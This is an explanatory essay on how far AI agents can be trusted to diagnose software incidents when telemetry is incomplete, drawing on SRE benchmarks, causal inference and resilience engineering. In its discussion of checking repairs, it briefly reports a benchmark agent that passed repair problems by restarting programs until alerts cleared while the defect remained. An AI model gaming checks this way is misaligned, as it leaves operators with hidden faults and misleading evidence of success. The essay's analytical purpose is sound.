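# Trusting AI agents to diagnose incidents in systems they cannot fully observe

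## What incident diagnosis involves and what an agent can see

An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a computer service that people must respond to, and diagnosing it means finding out why it happened. Responders usually work in site reliability engineering (SRE), which keeps large software services running, and they take turns on call so that an automatic alert always reaches somebody. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now give part of this work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses a query or command, reads the result and decides what to do next.

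Diagnosing incidents is hard mainly because companies build their services from many small programs, called microservices, that call each other over a network. A fault in one often shows up first as trouble in another. A large online shop has dozens or hundreds of microservices, and *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (Huye, 2026) reports more than 12 million running copies of them at Meta.

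### An incident in an online shop

This fictional incident is simpler than most real ones. At 19:04 on a Thursday, an alert reaches the on-call engineer of an online shop because 8% of customers who press "pay" are getting an error. The checkout service gets the cost of sending each parcel from a delivery-price service, which gets its rates from a courier company. The engineer checks the telemetry, the records that the system keeps about itself, which come in three types.

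- A log is a record of an event: `19:03:52 delivery-price: out of memory, restarting`
- A metric is a measurement of the running system: `19:03 delivery-price memory: 511 of 512 MB`
- A distributed trace is the record of one request's path through the services that handled it: `checkout 6.2 s > delivery-price 2.0 s (timeout), 2.0 s (timeout), 2.0 s (timeout)`

These definitions follow OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting and processing telemetry. Kim, Park and colleagues point out in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026) that each type of telemetry gives only a partial view of the system. From the trace alone, the engineer could tell that checkout tried three times to get a price, then stopped, but not that memory was involved.

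At 19:15 she switches the shop to a flat delivery fee, so checkout no longer needs the delivery-price service and orders go through again. This is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not anyone understands the cause, and she does not yet understand it. By 19:40 she has read enough to write a diagnosis, a statement of what caused the incident and how the cause produced the symptoms. Her diagnosis is that the delivery-price service ran out of memory and kept restarting, and checkout timed out waiting for it. The propagation path is the chain of components through which the fault led to the symptom, here from delivery-price to checkout.

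A week later the team holds an incident review, which many companies call a postmortem, and writes up what it learns. A colleague had halved the service's memory on Tuesday to save money. The marketing team had sent out a discount code at 19:00 on Thursday. Checkout repeats every failed request twice, which tripled the load on a service that was already failing. Probably none of these would have caused an incident alone, and engineers call such conditions contributing factors. Many analyses and benchmarks instead attribute an incident to a root cause, a single origin or small set of origins, though resilience engineers criticise the term. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, uses the term but notes that engineers can often find only probable causal factors in live systems, because several factors may act together and reproducing the failure to confirm the cause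 may mean more downtime.

### How an agent investigates

The same chapter describes troubleshooting as a cycle of guessing a cause and testing the guess, and agents work in much the same way. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design as a loop of thought, action and observation. In the fictional shop, the loop would run roughly like this.

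The model receives the alert and a list of the tools the agent may use. It first suspects that a new release of checkout broke something. This is a sensible start, since Google's engineers also recommend checking the most recent changes first. But the deployment history shows that the last release went out six days ago, so the model suspects the courier company instead. It queries the traces, which show that the courier is responding in its usual 150 milliseconds but that most failed requests never reach it. The model now suspects that delivery-price itself is failing. Queries for logs and memory use support this hypothesis, and the agent writes in its diagnosis that delivery-price ran out of memory under evening traffic and checkout timed out. The agent transcript is the record of its reasoning, queries and results.

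That diagnosis is correct but incomplete. It leaves out Tuesday's change because the colleague made it by hand and the deployment history lists only releases.

Vendors describe the loop in similar terms. The DevOps Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, pursues several rival hypotheses at once, looks for evidence against each, and keeps a written journal as it works. In AWS's example, the agent rules out a slow payment gateway because the gateway slowed down only after the checkout trouble began. In Microsoft's example for its Azure SRE Agent, an order page is failing. The agent rules out a recent deployment, finds the database at 98% of capacity and concludes that a table lacks an index, so each query has to read 2.1 million rows. Both are teaching examples, not measured results. Microsoft's diagnosis is also incomplete, because the errors began 30 minutes earlier and a missing index doesn't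 explain why they started then, unless somebody had just removed the index.

Automation in this field is much older than language models. Conventional tools use statistical rules to turn raw telemetry into alerts, then group the alerts that seem related. Riddell and colleagues rebuilt such a pipeline for their experiments. It flags metrics that stray more than three standard deviations from their mean, calls between services with unusual response times or status codes, and log messages that are rare or marked as errors. It then merges the alerts by time or by component, and an engineer has to work out what they mean. Many teams also use runbooks, which are fixed procedures for known problems. A scripted runbook follows the same steps every time, whereas an agent chooses each query based on the last result and writes an explanation in prose. AWS still groups alerts before its agent starts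 to investigate.

The older layer is not obviously the weaker one, either. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on live test applications, deliberately breaking something about sixty times per run. This technique, called fault injection, lets researchers know the correct diagnosis. The best method scored 41.3 points out of 100, using a rule engine to group the alerts and calling a language model only once per round. A scripted runbook with no language model scored 33.5, ahead of every method in which a model steered its own investigation. The limits of 110 seconds per round and under $8 per run put slower methods at a disadvantage, so a longer investigation with a stronger model might well score higher. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more agentic tool is better at diagnosis.

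### What the agent cannot see

Engineers and agents both work under partial observability, meaning that the available evidence does not reveal the whole state of the system. Partial observability has several causes, which require different remedies.

An agent cannot query data that a system never recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains that application code must first emit telemetry. If no programmer made delivery-price record the size of each order, no query on Thursday night will recover it. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta’s microservice architecture*, report that branches of Meta's traces stop at services without tracing code. The tracing system then infers a placeholder from the caller's records, and the placeholder sometimes has no name. Alerts can also miss failures. According to *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's own agents by Papapanagiotou,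 Malesevic and colleagues, engineers tend to add alert rules in reaction to past failures, so the rules catch known kinds of failure but are less reliable for new ones. Google now also searches support tickets and public forums for signs of outages that its metrics missed.

Other signals once existed but were discarded or lost. Traces are bulky, so companies keep only a sample, and OpenTelemetry gives 5% as an example rate. If the system chooses which traces to keep when requests begin, before any have failed, it cannot guarantee that it will keep the failures. Suppose a fault hits 40 customers of the shop. At 5%, the shop keeps two of those traces on average, and with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, it keeps none. Meta also caps the rate at which it collects traces and deletes telemetry after a limited time, partly to save storage and partly as a matter of policy. Lost data and faulty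 instrumentation can also damage the traces that are kept. Huye found such errors in 85 to 99% of traces in two public datasets from the Chinese company Alibaba. A reconstruction tool repaired some of the damage, recovering traces 1.14 to 2.71 times as large as simpler methods did. But systems drop trace records during overloads, when an investigator is most likely to want them.

Permissions can hide data that exists. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent has no access to anything until its owner assigns it resource groups (bundles of cloud resources). In its deployment advice for the DevOps Agent, AWS warns that the agent can miss the root cause if its owner hasn't connected an important account or data source. AWS also advises against granting access to everything, because a very broad scope slows investigations, and recommends matching the agent's access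 to the duties of one on-call team. This advice is reasonable, but an agent limited to one team's systems may miss a problem that started in another's. The gap can also be hard to spot in the transcript, which will show an error message if a query was refused but no sign of an account that was never connected.

It is harder to give an agent a view into another company's systems. The shop can time the courier's answers, but it cannot look inside the courier's computers. Customers of cloud platforms are in the same position. Google describes a case from App Engine, its service for running other people's applications, in which an internal customer saw response times rise nearly tenfold. The customer found no change in its own code or traffic to explain the rise, and could only ask whether something in the platform had changed. The platform's developers could look inside it, but they also found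 nothing odd at first.

Human decisions are often missing from telemetry. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the record of what responders did during an incident is scattered across chat messages, notes and command lines, and Google has built an AI system to piece it together. Such a system can recover what people typed, but it would miss a decision to halve a memory limit if two colleagues agreed on it aloud and never wrote it down.

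Even when the telemetry is complete, there can be too much of it for an agent to read. Kim and colleagues worked with OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures with 68.5 gigabytes of telemetry, or more than 523 million lines. No model can take in that much at once, so in the agent system they studied, one agent reasons and gives instructions while a second writes code to search the data and sends back a summary. The first agent draws the conclusion without ever reading the records themselves. Riddell and colleagues also had to reduce their data, and kept only the first instance of log messages that recurred in bulk. Any such selection requires guessing what matters before anyone knows the cause.

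With this much missing, the surviving evidence can fit more than one cause.

### Restoring, locating and explaining

"Solving an incident" can mean three different tasks. The first is restoring service, which the shop's engineer did at 19:15 with a flat fee. The second is locating the faulty component, which she had done by 19:40. The third is explaining why the incident was possible, which took a week and several conversations.

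Google's handbook tells engineers to restore service first in a major outage and to resist the instinct to look for the cause. Agents, too, can repair a service without having correctly diagnosed the failure. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 staged failures and asked for a diagnosis and then a repair, without telling them whether the diagnosis was right. After a correct diagnosis, the repair worked in 68 to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. After a wrong one, it still worked in 22 to 62%. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes it kept trying. In one configuration, it averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better at both tasks, but recovery will still be weak evidence that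 the diagnosis was correct.

An agent can also locate a fault without managing to repair it. In SRE-Marathon, the best method correctly located 49% of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4% in time. The time limit partly explains the low repair rate, because each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes. In one run, the coding agent Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the safety rules rejected. It reached the correct repair two minutes before the fault expired, too late for the repair to take effect.

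A diagnosis can name the correct component without a verified path from that component to the symptom. Such a diagnosis is ungrounded and only partly right, and an engineer who acts on it is relying on luck.

Neither benchmark tests the third task. Clark and colleagues score a diagnosis on whether it identifies the originating component, describes the fault and gets its extent right. Tian and colleagues check whether it identifies the service and the faulty artifact, such as a piece of code or a setting. An injected fault has no organisational history, such as a decision to halve the memory to save money or a marketing team's failure to mention a discount. So a high score on either benchmark is no evidence that an agent can explain how an organisation came to have an incident.

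Trust in an agent may therefore be justified for one task but not another, and companies already grant it selectively. Google rates its agents on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1 the agent investigates and a person does the rest, at level 2 it may act once a person approves, and at level 3 it acts alone in narrow, well-defined situations. Google's AI Operator agent works at level 3 for minor incidents and at level 2 for critical operations. AWS lets its agent write a repair plan and leaves the operator to carry it out. Both companies are more cautious about letting agents act than about letting them investigate, because a wrong action does immediate damage.

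Ranking these tasks by how easily someone can catch a mistake nearly reverses the order. AI Operator waits for a set time after a repair and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. That check is quick and easy, if imperfect. Clark and colleagues note that in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert went away, even though the defect remained. Checking a location takes longer because someone has to follow the path through the logs and traces. Nothing alerts anyone to a wrong explanation in an incident review. The shop's engineer could reasonably let an agent switch on the flat fee, accept its finding about delivery-price after reading the log lines herself, and still ask her colleagues what happened on Tuesday.

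## Why incomplete evidence can fit more than one cause

During an incident, many measurements change at once, and an investigator has to work out which changes caused the others. Often two or more explanations fit all the recorded evidence, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Analyzing the same records more carefully doesn't always show which explanation is correct.

### Why signals that move together can mislead

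Two signals can move together because something else drives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of a cock that crows before every sunrise without causing it, and notes that two effects of a common cause can follow each other just as reliably. In the fictional shop, suppose the discount code also brought a rush of visitors who slowed the image service at 19:02, two minutes before the checkout alert. The same sequence might occur at every sale. An agent that looks for the earliest problem would find the image service, even though it didn't contribute to the checkout failure.

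The largest symptom can also appear far from its cause. In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated disturbances that grow as they spread. With ten variables, a variable that was only affected changed more than a true cause did in about 60% of trials. Methods that rank variables by how much they changed put all the true causes at the top in only 14% of trials. The researchers designed this simulation to mislead such methods, and real systems may be easier to diagnose. On recordings from Sock Shop, a small test application, one such method ranked the right service first 75% of the time.

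Feedback makes it hard even to tell where a failure begins. *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes an outage at the messaging company Slack in which engineers first noticed an overloaded database. Slack keeps frequently used data in a cache, a fast store that reduces the number of requests to the database. Routine maintenance was restarting a helper program on the cache servers, and each restart replaced a full cache server with an empty one. More requests therefore went to the database, which became too slow to answer them. The cache could not refill without those answers, so the database stayed overloaded. Users' apps added to the load by automatically retrying failed requests.

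Engineers call this a metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper by Amazon employees, explains that the system stays degraded even after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues, quoted on the engineer Brooker's blog (2021), regard the feedback loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start it. That makes sense for anyone trying to prevent the next outage, but somebody who asks what went wrong at six that morning probably wants to hear about the restarts, and both answers fit the same evidence.

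Loops limit statistical methods too. Schkoda and Janzing (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, prove that their method can find a single root cause if the system has no loops and the disturbance is strong enough. With loops, it returns a shortlist containing the root cause and any of its direct causes that are in a loop with it.

*PORCA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that unmonitored parts of a system can create apparent causal links between the monitored parts, and argues that extra monitoring alone rarely solves this in practice. In an example adapted from Rahman and colleagues, suppose the shop's delivery-price and checkout services share a machine, and nobody records how busy it is. A fault in delivery-price alone could then produce the same data as separate faults in both services. Some patterns in the data would prove that checkout was also faulty,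 but without them, both explanations remain possible.

### A capacity shortage or a broken cache

The following calculation shows which evidence helps tell two causes apart. Its numbers are invented, though Anthropic has reported a real incident that involved a broken cache. Suppose a service is overloaded, and an agent considers two causes. Either the service has too few servers for its traffic, or its cache has broken and left the servers with extra work. From past incidents, the agent estimates an 80% probability of a capacity shortage and a 20% probability of a broken cache.

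The agent updates these figures using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each figure by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that cause were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The second piece of evidence below is a low cache hit rate, which means the cache is answering an unusually small share of requests.

| | Capacity shortage | Broken cache |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 20% |
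| Chance of an overload under this cause | 90% | 90% |
| Probability after seeing the overload | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a low hit rate under this cause | 5% | 90% |
| Probability after seeing the low hit rate | about 18% | about 82% |

The overload doesn't change the probability of either cause because it is equally likely under both. The hit rate raises the probability of a broken cache from 20% to about 82%. Multiplying each cause's initial probability by the probability of seeing that hit rate gives 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for the broken cache and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the other cause, so the broken cache accounts for 0.18 of the 0.22 total.

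Suppose the agent never looks at the cache and instead queries processor use, response times, timeouts and queue lengths, which are all effects of the overload. If the results are equally likely under both causes, its probabilities for the two causes should still be 80% and 20% after a hundred such queries. Its transcript will be long and full of evidence consistent with a capacity shortage, which a reader could easily mistake for thoroughness.

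Repeating the useful query doesn't help much either. A second dashboard may show the same low hit rate because it uses the same counter, and if that counter is faulty, both readings are wrong. An agent that treats the two readings as independent will multiply by the same factors again and raise the probability of a broken cache from 82% to almost 99%, although it has learned nothing new.

Adding agents doesn't solve this problem if they all lack the same data. If five agents can see the server metrics but not the cache, all five should report that a capacity shortage is 80% likely. Their agreement contains no more information than one report. A sixth agent that could read the cache's hit rate would favour the cache as the cause, but a majority vote would overrule it five to one. A second agent might still catch a mistake in the first one's reasoning, but it can't supply the missing measurement.

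The 82% is also reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct. At Slack, the overloaded database kept the cache from filling. If the agent looks an hour into an overload of that type, a low hit rate might be 60% likely even when the original problem was a lack of capacity. The same reading would then raise the probability of a broken cache only from 20% to about 27%. The agent would do better to check whether the hit rate fell before or after the load rose. The calculation also assumes that there are only two possible causes. If the true cause is a third one that the agent hasn't thought of, the two probabilities will still add up to 100%, and a wrong answer may look very likely.

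### Observing a system and intervening in it

Reading the hit rate is an observation, whereas an intervention deliberately changes part of the system to see what follows. If the hit rate falls by itself, whatever lowered it may also have caused the errors by another route. That explanation becomes much less likely if the errors stop after an engineer deliberately restores the hit rate at a time she chose.

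The strongest form of intervention is a controlled test. In the cache example, engineers could send a randomly chosen 5% of requests to a spare cache known to be healthy. If 8% of ordinary requests fail but only 1% of those in the test group do, the state of the old cache is affecting the errors. Heavier traffic can't explain the difference because both groups faced the same traffic. The test group has to be small because sending half of all requests to the healthy cache, for example, would reduce the load on the shared servers for everyone and shrink the difference between the groups. The result also wouldn't explain how the cache broke.

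A rollback, which replaces a new release with the previous version, usually gives weaker evidence because it changes everything at once and leaves no group for comparison. If errors stop a minute later, the release may well be the cause. But a rollback normally also restarts the program, and the restart alone may have stopped the errors by clearing a full memory. Traffic may also have dropped, or a colleague may have fixed something else. If engineers put the release back and the errors returned, coincidence would be much less plausible, but few would want to expose paying customers to the errors again. They can run the test on a copy of the system instead if the copy reproduces the real load.

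Recovery after an action is even weaker evidence for a diagnosis, because many actions relieve more than one problem. Suppose that adding servers restores service 95% of the time after a capacity shortage and 70% of the time after a cache failure, because extra servers can absorb the extra work. An agent that never checked the cache adds servers, and the service recovers. The agent should raise its estimated probability of a capacity shortage from 80% to only about 84%. If the cache had failed, the recovery would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis, and the company would pay for servers it doesn't need. This is one possible reason Clark and colleagues found that repairs often worked after wrong diagnoses.

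Slack's outage shows that an incident can also continue after its cause is removed. Engineers paused the maintenance early on, before they suspected it was connected to the incident, but the outage continued because the feedback loop no longer depended on its trigger. An investigator who assumed that removing a cause always ends the incident would have wrongly ruled out the maintenance. Nolan also reports that the same maintenance step had run twice in the previous week without any incident. The third time, it coincided with the day's peak in traffic. Slack eventually recovered after its engineers limited how many users could connect, rewrote an inefficient database query and spread that query over more copies of the database. The recovery alone can't show how much each change contributed.

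### What a map of the system can guarantee

Each observation can rule out more possible causes if the investigator knows which components affect which. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (Ikram, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Purdue University, proves how much this knowledge helps in an idealised case with a single root cause. It represents the system as a causal graph, with an arrow from each component to every component it directly affects. A failure is a change in how one component behaves. The investigator can test whether any component's measurements look different since the failure.

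If they look the same, the root cause can't be that component or anything upstream of it. If they look different, the root cause must be that component or something upstream. Each test therefore eliminates part of the graph, much as each answer does in the game of twenty questions. For *n* components, none with more than *d* direct causes, the number of tests needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

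log₂ *n* + *d* log₁₊*d* *n*

where the base of the second logarithm is 1 + *d*. Ikram and colleagues give a method that achieves this, and prove that no method using only such tests can do better, apart from a constant factor. For 1,000 components with at most three direct causes each, the formula gives about 25, whereas testing every component would take 1,000.

The proof assumes a single root cause, a complete and correct graph, no unrecorded common causes, and tests that never err. The shop's incident violates the first assumption because it had at least three contributing factors. When Ikram and colleagues simulated the strategy with realistic amounts of data, its accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, because one wrong test result sends the search into the wrong part of the graph. A real incident may provide even less data. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural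 Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts often have only a few samples from the failure, or just one.

A second theorem in the Purdue paper is closer to practice because it allows several root causes and a causal graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. Normal telemetry usually can't provide a more complete graph, since different causal graphs can generate identical data. Under these conditions, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of components. Ikram and colleagues tried the resulting method on four real outages of a production application and asked its engineers to look for the true cause in a list of ten possible causes. The most successful version ranked the true cause first in two outages, fifth in one and seventh in one. That would be a useful shortlist for an engineer, but four outages are very few, and another version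 of the method missed the cause in two of them.

This second theorem still assumes that there are no unrecorded common causes. Rahman and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, tested what happens without that assumption in 52 cases from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose true causal graph is known. No method can name a variable that is missing from its data, so when the true cause was hidden, they counted an answer as perfect if it named everything that cause directly affected. The 2025 method gave a perfect answer in every case when all variables were visible, but in only half of them when the true cause was hidden. Rahman and colleagues' new method, which explicitly models hidden common causes, gave a perfect answer in 88% of cases when all variables were visible, and that figure fell by only a few percentage points when the cause was hidden. Schkoda and Janzing also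 conclude that if the origin was not recorded, the best available answer is the earliest affected points that were. In the shop, that answer might be delivery-price's memory limit, but it could not be the colleague's wish to save money.

Background knowledge can fill some of the gaps. *MetaRCA* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose which types of fault tend to cause which, then strengthened or weakened those links using 563 fault reports from the telecoms company China Unicom and telemetry from earlier failures. On 311 test failures, 59 of them from China Unicom's live systems, the resulting system identified the faulty service 29 percentage points more often than its strongest rival. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge, but it has the same role as the 80% and 20% in the cache example and can likewise mislead when today's incident is unlike the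 earlier ones.

### What makes something a cause

Even with perfect information, an investigator needs a standard for calling one event the cause of another. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. This test fails when something else would have caused the same harm. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, yet most people would say that Suzy broke it.

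*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises a definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl to handle such cases. Under the definition, one thing is an actual cause of another if it meets three conditions.

1. Both of them really happened.
2. If the first had been different, the second would not have happened, provided that certain other facts stay as they actually were.
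3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary.

The second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't meet the condition, because removing it doesn't save the bottle, whichever facts about the actual event we hold fixed.

The definition yields more than one cause for the online shop's outage. Suppose the outage needed the halved memory, the discount code and the repeated requests together. Then each is a cause, because removing any one would have prevented the outage, and the definition doesn't identify any of them as the root cause. Suppose instead that either the halved memory or the discount code would have been enough without the other. Halpern's definition then counts the two together as a cause, but neither by itself. Thursday's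 telemetry might look identical in both cases because it covers only an evening when both conditions were present. The team would have to replay the traffic on a test copy with the old memory limit to tell the cases apart.

The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model, and Halpern shows that adding a variable can turn part of a cause into a cause. He restricts the definition to systems without feedback, so a retry loop would have to be modeled as a sequence of separate moments. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, only that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and derives twelve formal definitions of its own. Accepting only one root cause in a benchmark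 fixes the choice of variables and definition in advance, which makes scoring easier but doesn't make every other answer false.

### Whether engineers are any better placed

Engineers face all of these limits too. If two causes would produce the same data, an experienced engineer can't use that data to tell them apart any better than an agent can. Engineers also settle on a favourite theory and stop looking, and an agent can run fifty queries in the time a person takes to run five. When the decisive measurement is already in the telemetry, the agent may well find it first.

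But engineers can gather more evidence. They can add a measurement and wait for the next failure, or ask a colleague whether anyone changed the memory limit. During the incident at Slack, specialists in different parts of the infrastructure joined the response. Some looked for the cause of the unusual load while others worked on reducing it. After restricting how many users could connect, they relaxed the limit too quickly and the database overload returned, so they then raised the limit in smaller steps. They learned roughly how much load the system could handle, but more requests failed in the process.

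Much of this advantage comes from access and permission, and companies can give agents both. The easiest step is to let the agent read more, since one extra metric helped more than five extra agents in the cache example. An agent could also message the people who recently worked on a service, or draft a new log line for an engineer to approve. Controlled tests on live traffic need more caution because a mistake affects customers, but a company could let an agent propose a test and have a person start it, with a small test group and an automatic stop if errors rise. A more capable model would probably use the same access better, by choosing better questions and thinking of more possible causes.

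## What resilience engineering says about causes

Even with all the evidence about an incident, an investigator has to decide what to call the cause. Resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complex systems working under stress and surprise, grew out of research on accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals. Its researchers generally think that a serious failure has several contributing factors and that whoever writes the account chooses among them. If they are right, a diagnosis can identify a real fault, well supported by telemetry, and still mislead the reader about why the incident happened.

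### Faults that do harm only together

*How Complex Systems Fail* is a short treatise on patient safety by the physician Richard Cook, which software engineers later took up. It argues that hazardous systems have so many defences that a single fault rarely gets through. Backups, procedures and experienced staff stop most problems early, so a catastrophe needs several small faults at once, each of them necessary but not enough on its own.

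Cook adds that such faults are always present. Removing them all would cost too much, and which ones would matter is hard to tell before an accident. The set of faults also keeps changing as people change the technology and the way they work. Slack's cache maintenance, for example, had twice been harmless before it coincided with peak traffic.

An agent that searches the shop's telemetry for flaws will probably find one on any evening, even when every order goes through. Finding a flaw is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to the incident. It would help anyone reading the diagnosis to know how long the flaw had been there and what was different on the night of the incident.

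Cook concludes that attributing an accident to a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific. His premises don't fully support that conclusion. If five conditions were each necessary, none of them was the whole cause, but an engineer can still sensibly single one out, for instance because it is the only one she can change tonight. The premises also describe well-defended systems, unlike a hobbyist's website that goes down when its only disk fills up.

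John Allspaw, an engineer who ran large websites, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a post on his blog Kitchen Soap, that everyone in his industry should read Cook's text. He wasn't sure Cook had ever considered web infrastructure, but thought the text applied to it. Software may fit Cook's description of constantly changing faults even better than medicine does, because engineers can change a large service many times a day.

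### Where an investigation stops

Every cause has earlier causes. The shop ran short of memory because its memory limit had been halved, and the limit had been halved to save money. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote that identifying the causes of an accident depends on a pragmatic stopping rule, which determines when people stop looking for earlier causes.

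Investigators seldom state their stopping rule in a written diagnosis, so the point where they chose to stop can look like a discovered fact. The reader can't tell whether they reached a natural end, ran out of time or ran out of data. The shop's agent stopped at the memory shortage because its tools didn't show what had caused it, but its diagnosis reads as though there was nothing more to find.

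Human investigators have comparable limits. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all assumed much the same model of how accidents happen. The causes investigators found reflected that model. The same researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could see a practical remedy. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) call the choice of where to stop arbitrary and say that it largely determines which causes a report emphasises.

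An agent's instructions and tools guide its diagnosis as a manual would. If its owner asks which service is faulty, the agent will name one. Some benchmarks encourage this by penalising answers that include extra factors.

A second opinion on what caused an incident may not help. In 2010 a patient recovering from heart surgery at a Swedish university hospital was moved to a different intensive care unit because of a bed shortage, and a nurse later found the patient lifeless. The hospital, the health regulator and the national accident authority each investigated. Their investigations took 4, 24 and 33 months, and their reports ran to 14, 18 and 81 pages. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson coded the causes in each report by when and where they arose in *One event, three investigations* (2017). All three reports placed the causes close to the death in time and space, and described them as departures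 from normal practice.

The three investigations may have agreed because they shared a stopping rule, much as the five agents in the cache example shared a blind spot, so their agreement may be weaker confirmation than it looks. However, the study covers only one death, and Wrigstad and colleagues began from the view that investigators choose causes rather than find them, so their coding may partly reflect that view.

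In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats the selection of events for a causal chain as subjective. Her method, STAMP, instead treats safety as a problem of control. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008) summarises STAMP as the view that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to handle an outside disturbance, a broken component or a harmful interaction between components. The analyst has to find out why the controls were ineffective.

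In the shop, this would mean asking who was allowed to change a memory limit, whether anyone had to approve the change, and how they would have learned that the new limit was too low. Those questions lead to Tuesday's decision even though nothing was broken on Tuesday. The analyst still has to choose how far up the organisation to take them. The leading researchers also do not all agree. Leveson edited a book on resilience engineering with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods in 2006, but her *Safety III* (2020) presents her approach as an alternative to Hollnagel's.

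### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

People who review an incident know its outcome, which the people involved did not know at the time. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes experiments on how this knowledge affects judgement. In one, anesthesiologists who read that a case had ended badly rated the care as substandard, while those who read of a neutral outcome rated identical care as acceptable. In others, people who knew the outcome of an event overestimated how likely it had seemed beforehand. This effect, called hindsight bias, persisted even when the researchers warned people about it.

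Woods and Cook argue that the search for causes tends to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. In 1947, for example, investigators were blaming military air crashes on pilot error. The psychologists Fitts and Jones studied the cockpits and found that pilots often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of how designers had laid them out. Better layouts improved performance, which replacing the pilots would not have done.

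Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, uses the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, to explain how investigators can make a tidy story out of scattered evidence. The official investigators concluded that the crew had been in a hurry, citing the captain's request to keep the speed up and, ten minutes later, the first officer's remark that they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and that the investigators supplied the theme connecting them. He argues that remarks chosen because they fit a theme can't also serve as independent evidence for it, though he doesn't show that the crew were unhurried.

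The same thing can happen with logs. An agent that suspects timeouts will search several hours of records for timeouts. If its diagnosis lists five lines from five unrelated moments and leaves out the quiet periods between them, they can look like one developing failure.

Dekker also separates using "if only" to suggest improvements from using it to explain what someone did. Suppose a review concludes that the outage would have been 20 minutes shorter if the engineer had checked memory first. That may be true, and it may be a good reason to put memory on the main dashboard, but it doesn't explain why she checked something else. To explain that, the reviewer has to reconstruct what she could see at the time, which is often much less than what the system recorded. An agent that writes a review from the complete record could easily miss this difference. The experiments on hindsight tested people,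 so they don't show whether language models have the same bias.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. When the network failed, visitors to many of its customers' sites saw only error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed review, so readers can follow the failure step by step.

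Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model reads a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file, and Cloudflare sent it to its entire network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change to database permissions, intended to improve security and reliability. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables describing the same data. The query didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicate rows. The resulting file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features. The software had no way to handle the error, so it crashed. The crash happened in the core proxy, which carries customers' traffic, so requests failed across the network.

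Even this account has inconsistencies. The file normally held about 60 features, so it must have more than tripled to exceed 200, but Cloudflare says in one place that it doubled and in another that the query's output more than doubled. The first failures occur at 11:20 in the text of the review and at 11:28 in its timeline. The timeline shows about three hours of disruption before the main repair, whereas Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from the following month, gives two hours and ten minutes. The company may have measured different things. Still, Cloudflare had full access to the systems and the people involved, and a reader should expect at least as many inconsistencies in an agent's diagnosis.

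The table lists the trigger first, then the other conditions that made the outage possible.

| What contributed | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The permission change at 11:05 | No outage that day, although a later change could have exposed the same weakness |
| A query that didn't specify its database | The file would have stayed the same |
| A fixed limit of 200 features | The file might have loaded, with unknown effects on bot detection |
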